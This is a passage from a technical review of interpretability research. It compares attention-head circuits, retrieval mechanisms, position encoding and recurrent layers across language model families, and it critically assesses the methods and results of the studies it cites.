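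OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that mixtures of experts build such tasks on these heads, perhaps because the sparse experts need a stable way to move information between positions. This is still a guess, because Xu tested only one such model and the margin on the greater-than task was 6 points against 5. Xu also had only one training run per model, so we don't know how much the main cause would vary if Pythia were trained again. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one on just 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues that found the original circuit. The two set-ups evidently differ in some important way, so comparing Xu's circuits with that one is risky.

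### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the words were, keeping the model and task fixed. Each prompt had five random words, a sixth word to remember, ten distracting words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth word next. Using the ACDC search described in the previous section, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested four ranges of word frequency and a mixed condition, with three repetitions per model in each.

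The circuits overlapped surprisingly little. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared 39% of their combined edges, and two circuits for different ranges shared 37%. Much of the difference between circuits therefore comes from the search, which finds a different circuit each time it runs on a new sample of words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one frequency range. The improvement on the other ranges was 97% as large as on the edges' own range in the largest model, and 81% as large in the smallest, so edges that seemed specific to rare words also helped with common words. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in every condition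 recovered only 14–71%, so the core has to include edges missing from some conditions.

A test like this could miss real differences. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their method detected the difference. They got similar results when they repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement.

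This makes the prompt-dependent circuits that Franco and colleagues found with ACC++ harder to interpret, because nobody has tested whether they transfer between prompts. The search method also matters. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task. One method's circuit passed a patching test (0.89) and an ablation test (1.00), yet its 15 top-ranked components, 12 of them MLPs, included none of the heads known from earlier work. The full circuit is much larger, so it may still contain those heads.

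Some models outside the Pythia family also have a core that serves many kinds of input. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies how models favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. In both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, searches on separate types of prompt recovered 79 of the 80 heads that a search over all prompts had found, and Llama showed the same pattern. The models are therefore alike in how each reuses its own heads, but this does not show that the heads themselves are alike across models.

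None of this refutes Xu, who compared different models rather than different inputs, and compared them by the effects of removing heads rather than by their lists of edges. But it does mean that researchers can't conclude that two models work differently just because their circuits have different parts. Within one model, they can check whether such circuits work differently by moving edges from one to the other. They can't do this between Pythia and OLMo, because an edge in one has no counterpart in the other, so they have to rely on less direct evidence, such as Sun and Toneva's score or similar responses to the same change in the prompt.

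### Shared keys and values

Differences between families may also come from the design of attention. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head. This reduces the memory that a model needs for storing keys and values as it generates text. If a layer has $H$ query heads and $H_{kv}$ key-value heads, each group contains $r = H/H_{kv}$ query heads. Counting from zero, query head $h$ uses key-value head $g = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$:

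$$s^{h}_{ti} = \frac{(q^{h}_t)^\top k^{g}_i}{\sqrt d}, \qquad o^{h}_t = W_O^{h} \sum_{i \le t} a^{h}_{ti}\, v^{g}_i .$$

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so query heads 0 to 6 form one group. They can attend to different tokens because their queries differ. In the weather prompt, one might attend to the tool's name and another to the request. But all seven heads compare their queries with the same keys and average the same values.

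Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the sharing in grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention, by counting how many ablations, starting with the most damaging, it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
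|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copying from a repeated random sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that the model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

One to six ablations were enough in Qwen2.5, whatever the model's size, while Pythia needed as many as 135. There are several reasons to doubt that grouped-query attention causes this difference.

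Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts differed too, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen2.5. Some of the Pythia results are also odd. The 135 ablations in Pythia-160M removed nearly all of its 144 heads, which suggests that its MLPs supplied most of these answers. Pythia-6.9B required only 4 ablations on the facts it could recall, but 93 on the easier facts that the smaller models could also recall.

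The unit of ablation is another problem. Venkatesh explains the result by saying that removing one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it. If so, an ablation in Qwen2.5 removes more than an ablation in Pythia. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could silence up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 heads that Pythia-6.9B lost on the same copying task. A fairer comparison would remove the output of one query head at a time and leave the shared values intact. The paper is also inconsistent about what was removed. It attributes a 97% loss of accuracy on facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing a single key-value head in one place and to removing all the heads of the layer in another. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the text reports eight ablations on facts, but the table lists one.

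My main worry is that the decisive heads for both names and facts were in layer 0, the first layer, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Heads in that layer can read only the token vectors, and every later layer depends on their output, so removing one could well damage the model in general rather than a particular circuit. Venkatesh took the control heads from other layers, and removing them did no harm, but this shows only that layer 0 is important. Xu had the same problem with OLMo, whose successor heads were all in layer 0. Removing them caused an 81-point drop, but removing five random heads from that layer caused a 58-point drop on average. Xu therefore warns against drawing conclusions from early layers, even with controls from the same layer.

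Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found heads of this general sort in the first two layers of Llama and Qwen models. Removing these "universal heads" harmed many abilities at once. Other heads were more specialised, and removing five of them could cut performance in arithmetic or coding by up to 60% while mostly sparing unrelated tasks. Testing the effect of removal on unrelated tasks would also show which sort of head Venkatesh found. The argument doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-0.5B on the names task, because the decisive head is in the last layer and removing it made the model favour the wrong name.

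Grouped-query attention is evidently not enough to produce concentrated circuits. Gao and Gao traced in-context learning in three models that all use it, and found the computation spread over dozens of heads. Still, architecture probably shapes how a model uses its heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much the heads at different depths write in 2,211 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.82 for pairs from different families with the same architecture and 0.37 for pairs with different architectures. It was 0.78 for pairs within a family, so sharing a developer had no visible effect beyond that of sharing an architecture.

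### What a fair comparison must hold constant

If two tokenizers split a word differently, the same prompt has different token positions in the two models, and a patch at "the tool's name" may cover one token in one model and three in the other. Xu used only words that were single tokens in all three tokenizers, which excluded years from 1900 onwards. Tool names are too long for this, but researchers can treat the whole name as one span. The prompts should be worded the same in each model, apart from its native chat template.

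The unit of ablation should remove a comparable part of each model. Xu's groups of five query heads were about 4% of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, but only 2% of the 256 narrower heads in OLMo 1B. Whether the unit is a head or an edge also matters. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all outgoing edges of the selected components rather than only the selected edges, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 points, which hid most differences between circuits. Counting MLPs can also hide differences. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that MLPs make up most of what circuits for different tasks share, while attention heads appear mainly in the task-specific parts.

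The choice of metric alone can reverse a conclusion. Seth and colleagues ran one search method on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 models, on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. Patching scores were at least 0.91 for all twelve circuits, suggesting that the method works equally well on every model. When they instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma on the indirect-object task to 1.00 for Phi-2. The circuits kept about 70% of each model's components, so high patching scores are not surprising. Repeated searches found circuits that overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92, but this is less impressive given that two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. These results show that the same software runs on six model families, but they provide little evidence about whether the six use the same mechanism.

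Random controls need the same care, particularly for large groups of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines groups of heads that support copying from earlier text. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97% of the copying ability. In Pythia-2.8B, the group was so large that half of the control heads belonged to it. In such cases, removing the same heads and testing the model on an unrelated task would be a more informative control.

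Training is the hardest thing to hold constant. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that a circuit from one model should not count as definitive until it reappears in versions trained from other random starting weights. Pythia is one of the few families that offer such versions. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, researchers would have to train matched models with and without it, preferably several of each.

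## Finding an item in the prompt by its position or its content

Matched models do exist for another design choice, how a model encodes the order of its tokens. This choice affects how the model finds one item among many in a prompt, such as the right tool in a long list. Every family studied so far has attention heads that find the item, but the families differ in what those heads match on.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

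Induction heads continue repeated patterns. Two of them appeared in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends from the new A to the old B and raises the logit of B. It can find the old B because a previous-token head has stored information about A at that position. Researchers usually test for induction heads with a sequence of $n$ random tokens written twice. At position $t$ in the second copy, an induction head should attend to position $t-n+1$, which holds the token that followed the current one in the first copy. A head's score is therefore its mean attention weight $a_{t,\,t-n+1}$.

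In the weather prompt, an induction head alone can't select the tool. Once the model has written "get_current_", the two earlier continuations of that string, "temperature" and "wind", match equally well.

A retrieval head copies an item that the answer requires from anywhere in a long context, even if the words before the item do not match what the model has just written. To detect such heads, researchers hide a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask the model for it. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, give the standard score for a head $h$, which Wu and colleagues introduced:

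$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(g_h,\,k)\in T} \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|} .$$

$T$ is the set of tests, $k$ the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ the tokens that the head retrieved. A head counts as retrieving a token if it gives that token its largest weight when the model generates the same token. If it does so for four tokens of a ten-token needle, it scores 0.4 on that test. Heads that score above a threshold, often 0.1, count as retrieval heads. An induction head can also count as a retrieval head, because it can supply the rest of the needle once the model has copied the start, and the score includes those tokens.

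In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) looked for retrieval heads in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The needle was a random five-character passphrase placed in up to 8,192 tokens of text from public-domain books. Bayram's detector is simpler than the standard score. It measures how often, at the position where the answer begins, a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle. By this measure, retrieval heads made up 4.1% of heads in Llama 2, 4.6% in Llama 3.1, 7.5% in Qwen2.5 and 8.5% in OLMo-2.

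In OLMo-2, zeroing the outputs of the 87 retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. The same test on 58 heads in Qwen2.5 lowered recall only to 0.58. Recall counts only passphrases reproduced in full, so partial damage can look total: a model that got four of the five characters right would still score zero. OLMo-2 almost certainly needs some of the 87 heads, though, because zeroing random ones had no effect.

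It is less clear which heads belong on the list. Bayram also scored heads by how strongly the correct answer's tokens attend to the needle. When the two detectors selected the same number of heads, only 22% of all the heads selected in Qwen2.5 were found by both, and 47% in OLMo-2. The number of retrieval heads detected also varied across checkpoints from OLMo-2's training. It stayed near 100 for the first two trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449, but the finished model had only 87. Later training may have removed many of them, or the count may depend heavily on the detection settings.

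Families also differ in how evenly retrieval is spread across attention heads. Ma and Okazaki found it concentrated in a few heads in Llama 3.1 8B and more evenly distributed in Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3. They then trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, this raised Llama's average score by 2.3 points and Qwen3's by 0.9. Ma and Okazaki think the training signal was weaker in Qwen3 because its other heads made up for the ones switched off. But at this length, training Qwen3 against answers given with random heads switched off worked slightly better, so its gain may have little to do with retrieval heads.

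Counting heads is also less informative when heads differ in width. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with the same number of attention parameters, divided into either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The number of retrieval heads hardly changed, so they made up a larger share of the heads in models with fewer, wider heads. At three billion parameters, the model with the widest heads averaged 50.9 on a long-context benchmark and the one with the narrowest averaged 35.9, though they trained each model only once.

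### Answers from the prompt and answers from memory

A model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of copying from the prompt. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. Each question had a well-known answer, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and came after an altered passage. In one set, the passage gave a plausible wrong answer (New York instead of Seattle), and the model answered from the passage. In the other, a meaningless token such as a dash replaced the answer, so the model had to rely on memory.

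Basu and colleagues then patched in states from a run with an unrelated passage and question, and measured how much probability the model's answer lost. Patching about ten heads was enough to bring the probability of an answer from the passage below 5% on average. For answers from memory, they had to patch more than 30 heads to get a large effect, and the MLPs mattered more in all three models. The two kinds of answer shared few of their most important components. In Llama-3-8B, however, the last MLP also had a large effect on answers from the passage. These results mainly concern components that write directly to the output, so they leave out most of what the earlier layers do.

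Some of the heads attended to the answer's position in the passage even when the model answered from memory, so here too attention did not reliably show what the output depended on.

### Three ways to address an item

When a prompt lists twenty boxes and their contents, a retrieval head needs something in its query that matches the right box's key. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three kinds of information that could serve:

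- **Positional**: the item's place in the list, such as "the third box".
- **Lexical**: the word bound to the item, such as "the box with the pen".
- **Reflexive**: a pointer to the item itself, such as "box C".

All three normally lead to the same box, so we can't tell them apart from the model's answer alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell them apart by activation patching with a pair of prompts chosen so that the three lead to different boxes.

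| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bottle in box C | Bottle in box Q |
| Second | Pen in box A | Ball in box A |
| Third | Ball in box Q | Pen in box C |
| Fourth | Rock in box N | Rock in box N |
| Question | Where is the rock? | Where is the pen? |

Without a patch, the model answers N to the original prompt. The patch replaces the state at the last position with the state from the counterfactual run, at a layer where the model has worked out what to find but has not yet found it. In the counterfactual run, the item to find is the pen, which is third in the list and in box C. If the patched state holds "third", the model will read the third entry of the original list and answer Q. If it holds "pen", the model will find the pen in the original list and answer A. If it holds a pointer to C, the model will answer C. An answer of N means the patch had no effect.

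The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary for some questions. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes first, so its state can't include anything about tea. A search for tea won't match "Tim", so the lexical route can't answer "Who loves tea?" The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea". When "tea" recurs in the question, the model copies the pointer to that token and then to the last position, where an attention head follows it back to "Tim".

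An answer of C could also mean that the counterfactual run had already retrieved the letter C, with no pointer involved. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual answers that did not appear in the original prompt. Patching at the chosen layer then failed to produce the new answer, as expected if the patched state held a pointer to an item missing from the prompt. Patching one layer later did produce it, so by then the state held the answer itself.

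In a list of 20 entries, position almost entirely determined the output for entries at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers, and many of the errors fell on neighbouring entries. Lexical and reflexive information mostly determined the output there. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its entry, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last. The same pattern appeared in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

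Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in entry $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_R\} .$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive information point to. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single entry. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest for entries in the middle. With weights fitted to patching results from Gemma-2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities on new combinations of indices, where 1 means identical. A version in which position alone picked exactly one entry scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for assigning every entry the same probability.

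Earlier studies had found mainly positional retrieval, but those that explained a model's behaviour well used only two or three entries, too few for the positional signal to blur much. Prompt length also matters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread the list over about 10,000 tokens of filler, lexical retrieval weakened and the positional signal became almost useless in the first half of the list, apart from the first entry. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

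### Ordering IDs and lookback

The positional mechanism needs some record of which item came first, second or third. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced such records, called ordering IDs, using short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. An ordering ID is a pattern in a small part of the residual stream that marks a character, object or drink as the first or second of its kind.

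Prakash and colleagues call the general scheme a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as an ordering ID. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information that the model may need later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, travels to a later token. There it shapes a head's query, which matches the key formed from the address, and the head brings the payload forward. In Llama-3-70B, the story about Carla involves two lookbacks in a row:

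1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for Bob, Carla, the bottle and the cup carry their ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33–38, each drink's token holds copies of the IDs of its character and its object. These are the address. The payload is the drink's own ID.
3. The question supplies a second copy of the IDs for Carla and the cup, which reaches the last position by layer 34. Matching them with the address returns the ID "second drink".
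4. Between layers 52 and 56, this ID acts as a pointer in its turn. It matches the address at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

A test of the last step used a second story with new drinks and with the characters and objects in the opposite order. The answer to this story was "tea", its first drink. Copying the state at the last position from this story into the original run at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". The last position therefore held the drink's place in the order at earlier layers, before it held the drink itself.

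An induction head also matches a query to a key, but the repeated token supplies the reference, so the model doesn't have to carry it forward. The lookback suits questions that come after the material, because the model can attach addresses to items before it has any information about which one it will need. The same applies to tool descriptions, which come before the request that determines which tool is needed.

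### Items that change place

Later text in real prompts often updates earlier information. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Using path patching in CodeLlama-13B, they identified four groups of attention heads that together find an object.

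| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| D | Earlier mention of the box, early layers | Reads the phrase and links the object to the box |
| C | Final mention of the box, middle layers | Attends to the earlier mention and collects the object's position |
| B | Last position, middle layers | Attends to the final mention and passes the position on |
| A | Last position, late layers | Attends to the object and raises its logit |

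The circuit for an object in the initial description and the circuit for an object added later shared many heads in groups A and B, but few in groups C and D. Yet when Tang and colleagues replaced one circuit's heads with the other's, one group at a time, accuracy was highest when they replaced group D. Different heads in group D apparently do the same job, as in the Pythia circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared.

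The model gathers information about the box in question at the end instead of updating a record of all seven boxes after each instruction. Tang and colleagues tested for such a record with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from an internal state. At the last position, the probes predicted whether a mentioned object was in the box in question with an accuracy near 0.9. Their accuracy stayed below 0.3 when they had to predict the location of each mentioned object. The model also doesn't work through the instructions one by one across its layers.

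An instruction to remove an object leaves a "remove" tag on the object's token, which later lowers that object's rank among the possible answers, whichever box it was in. This gives correct answers as long as each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if a prompt asked the model to remove a hat from box 0 when the hat was in box 3. On such prompts, CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag in a single layer restored the hat to the answer in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. When the prompt removed an object and later put it into another box, CodeLlama left it out 62% of the time but Llama only 1%, so the larger model must have some way to override the tag.

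### Rotary encoding, its absence and sliding windows

The ordering IDs must come from somewhere, and the attention score in its basic form contains no information about distance. Most current models add it through rotary position encoding (RoPE). This method divides a query or key of length $d$ into $d/2$ pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$, it rotates pair $j$ through the angle $i\,\omega_j$, with

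$$\omega_j = \theta^{-2j/d}, \qquad (R_t q_t)^\top (R_i k_i) = q_t^\top R_{i-t}\, k_i .$$

$R_i$ is the combined rotation for position $i$, and $\theta$ is a constant called the base. In the equation on the right, the two rotations partly cancel, so the positions of the query and key affect the score only through the distance between them.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. With $d = 128$, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, as in Llama 2, and about 2.6 million with a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3.1. Fast pairs can single out the previous token, while slow pairs barely rotate over a few thousand tokens. Developers raise the base to extend a model's usable context. In Bayram's sample, the models with a higher base had more retrieval heads, though these models also differ in other ways.

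Bayram then tested which speeds retrieval depends on, extending an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yogatama. In the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2, zeroing the 16 slowest of the 128 dimensions lowered recall over 4,096 tokens from 1.00 to 0.885. Zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random dimensions lowered it only to 0.98. Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect on recall, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads of the same layers.

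With OLMo-2's rotary base, a distance of 4,096 tokens rotates the 16 slowest dimensions by less than three degrees. The model can therefore use them to compare the content of a query and a key almost regardless of how far apart the two are, which it must do to retrieve an item from an unknown position. Some models also use them for other things. Zeroing 16 of these slow dimensions raised perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) by 0.9% in OLMo-2 but by 10% in Qwen2.5.

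Patching changed recall in the same direction in all five models that Bayram studied, including Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The size of the effect is harder to compare. In Mistral, patching 31% of the retrieval heads had almost no effect, but patching all of them lowered recall by 0.69.

Some models leave out rotary encoding in certain layers, a design known as NoPE (no position encoding). In these layers, the attention score between two tokens depends only on their states, so identical keys at different distances get the same weight. Some information about order remains, because earlier layers may have written it into the residual stream and the causal mask still limits which tokens each position can use.

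A sliding window restricts a layer in another way, by letting each position attend only to the last $w$ tokens. If $w$ is 128, a head in that layer can't reach a tool description 2,000 tokens back. The information has to come through a global layer, which has no window, or in a series of short steps across many layers. Developers often use rotary encoding in the windowed layers and none in the global ones.

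### Which models retrieve by position

In September 2026, Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the patching test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to 22 models from eight families. They used 29 kinds of question about lists of 20 entries, with 1,000 prompts each, and calculated a positional ratio for each model:

$$r_{\mathrm{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R} .$$

$P$, $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of patched answers that matched the positional, lexical and reflexive predictions. A ratio of 1 means that as many answers matched the positional prediction as matched the predictions of the two content-based mechanisms combined.

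| Family | Position encoding | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B–72B) | Rotary, same in all layers | 0.82–1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | Rotary, same in all layers | 0.59–1.05 |
| Gemma 2 (2B–27B) | Rotary, same in all layers; half the layers windowed | 0.65–0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B–14B) | Rotary, same in all layers | 0.72–0.92 |
| Command R7B | Rotary in windowed layers, none in global layers | 0.53 |
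| SmolLM3 (3B) | Rotary in three of every four layers, no windows | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 (4B–27B) | Rotary with a higher base in global layers | 0.34–0.48 |
| Gemma 4 (2B–31B) | Rotary in windowed layers, partial rotary in global layers | 0.28–0.38 |

All 13 models with uniform rotary encoding have a ratio of at least 0.59, and all nine with varied encoding have a ratio of at most 0.53. But this gap is small compared with the effect of size, since Llama 3.1 models that differ only in size have ratios from 0.59 to 1.05. The groups also overlap on some individual questions. Models within a family are too similar to count as independent evidence, so the comparison is between eight families. The four with varied encoding would have the lowest ratios by chance one time in 70, which is suggestive but not overwhelming.

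Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in each of the 13 uniform models. Enouen and Galhotra describe these models as relying mainly on position, but in nine of them the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together decided more answers than position did. Many answers fitted none of the three mechanisms, up to 43% in the smallest Qwen3 model. Three models with recurrent layers had ratios between 0.59 and 0.72, higher than in any model with varied encoding.

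To isolate the effect of position encoding, Enouen and Galhotra compared three 665-million-parameter models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. The first uses rotary encoding and global attention in every layer. The second also uses rotary encoding in every layer, but limits attention to a window of 128 tokens in half of them. The third has the same windows but no rotary encoding in its global layers. The table gives results for the versions trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens. All scores are in per cent except the ratio.

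| Measure | Rotary, all global | Windows, rotary everywhere | Windows, no rotary in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional ratio (boxes task) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe reads an item's place in the list | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Return every value stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Pick one of four keys with no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
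| Pick one of four keys with two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

Removing rotary encoding from the global layers halved the positional ratio, while windows alone did not lower it. The result held after further training on longer sequences, with ratios of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13. The experiment is much better evidence of a cause than the 22-model survey, but it tested only one small model per design on a single task. All three models retrieve mainly by content, and even the one with rotary encoding throughout has a lower ratio than nearly all the models in the survey. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect, but its ratios should not be compared with those of larger models.

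The probe results suggest a reason. Probes read an item's place in the list less accurately from the model without rotary encoding in its global layers, but they read the object paired with each box at about 99% accuracy in all three models. Enouen and Galhotra think that such a model has difficulty forming ordering IDs because its layers with explicit positions cover only 128 tokens, while the layers that cover the whole list have no explicit positions. If they are right, narrower windows should lower the ratio further, but nobody has tested this yet.

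In the lower half of the table, the model with the lowest positional ratio was far better at returning several items but worse at telling similar keys apart. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to its reliance on content. That explanation fits the first result better than the second. Positional retrieval also has to match the key's content to find its place in the list, so it isn't obvious why it should lead to fewer mix-ups between similar keys. The model with windows and rotary encoding everywhere also did worse than the all-global one at picking a key, although its positional ratio was no lower. In the version trained on longer sequences, it returned none of the stored values in about half of its errors, so it may have failed for a different reason.

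The trade-off suggests that in tool use, models such as Command R7B might be more likely to confuse names like "get_current_temperature" and "get_current_wind_speed". But the keys in the experiment were random words with no descriptions attached, and the models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

Training data can also shift the balance between retrieval by position and by content. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to look up items in written lists of at most eight coloured shapes. The model learned to retrieve almost entirely by position and averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. The researchers then continued its training with pictures of the shapes, which have no fixed order, and later brought back some written lists. After this, the model retrieved mostly by content, even from text, and its accuracy on longer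 written lists rose to 69.5%. Inserting noise tokens to expose the text-only model to a wider range of positions raised its accuracy to only 57.5%, so longer inputs can't explain the whole gain.

Buzeta and colleagues found a similar shift towards content in the versions of Qwen models that also process images. In a text-only lookup task, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. A low positional ratio can therefore come from a model's training data as well as its position encoding, and the survey of 22 models cannot distinguish between these causes.

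## Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

The retrieval heads and lookbacks of the previous section need the keys and values of every earlier token, so a longer prompt uses more memory. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it once per token. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with only a few attention layers. Qwen3.5-9B has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent layers, while two of IBM's Granite-4.0-H models have 4 attention layers and 36 recurrent layers.

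### A memory of fixed size

The simplest recurrent layer of this kind is linear attention. Each position still produces a query, a key and a value, but the layer adds the product of value and key to a matrix $M$, then multiplies that matrix by the query:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = M_t q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i .$$

The sum on the right looks like ordinary attention without the softmax, which makes exact recall difficult. Suppose the state holds "mango = wood" and seven other entries. All keys have length one, and each of the other keys has a dot product of 0.3 with mango's. A query equal to mango's key returns the value for "wood" plus 0.3 times each of the seven other values. Softmax attention exponentiates its scores, so an entry with a score of 3 gets only about a thousandth of the weight of one with a score of 10. In linear attention, entries stay fully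 separate only if their keys are at right angles, and there can't be more such keys than each key has dimensions.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) sets out two refinements. DeltaNet removes the value that the state already holds under the new key before it writes the new one. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, also lets old content fade:

$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - \alpha_t M_{t-1} k_t\big)\, k_t^\top .$$

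The bracket is the new value minus what the faded state returns for the new key. The gates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. With $\beta_t$ close to 1 and a key of length one, reading the state with $k_t$ returns almost exactly $v_t$, whatever the state held under that key before. This is useful when text updates earlier information. However, fading gradually erases entries. If $\alpha_t$ were 0.99 at every token, less than 1% of an entry would remain after 500 tokens. State-space layers such as Mamba-2, which Granite-4.0-H uses, have a different origin but nearly the same update, except that they fade the state without the removal step.

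State size may not be what limits recall in practice. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that a linear-attention model could not reliably copy from its context after standard training, but reproduced long passages accurately after fine-tuning on copying. A model could also fail either when writing information to the state or when reading it back, and *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

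The recurrent state is a second channel between positions, alongside attention. The name of the temperature tool can enter the state at its own position and affect the prediction position much later, without any attention head attending to it. An attention map doesn't show this route, and attention knockout doesn't block it. *DeltaTrace* (2026) extends attribution to such routes by passing contributions backwards through every update of a Gated DeltaNet state, to the values, keys, queries and gates. Attribution has to include the gates because a token between the tool's name and the prediction position can weaken or overwrite the name's entry in the state.

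### Recall in small models

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several architectures on associative recall. Each prompt lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, so the right continuation of "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. With 32 pairs, the widest attention model gave the right answer a probability of 100%. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, reached 98.5%, Mamba 90.3% and DeltaNet 84.8%. Two other recurrent designs, H3 and Hyena, failed or did poorly.

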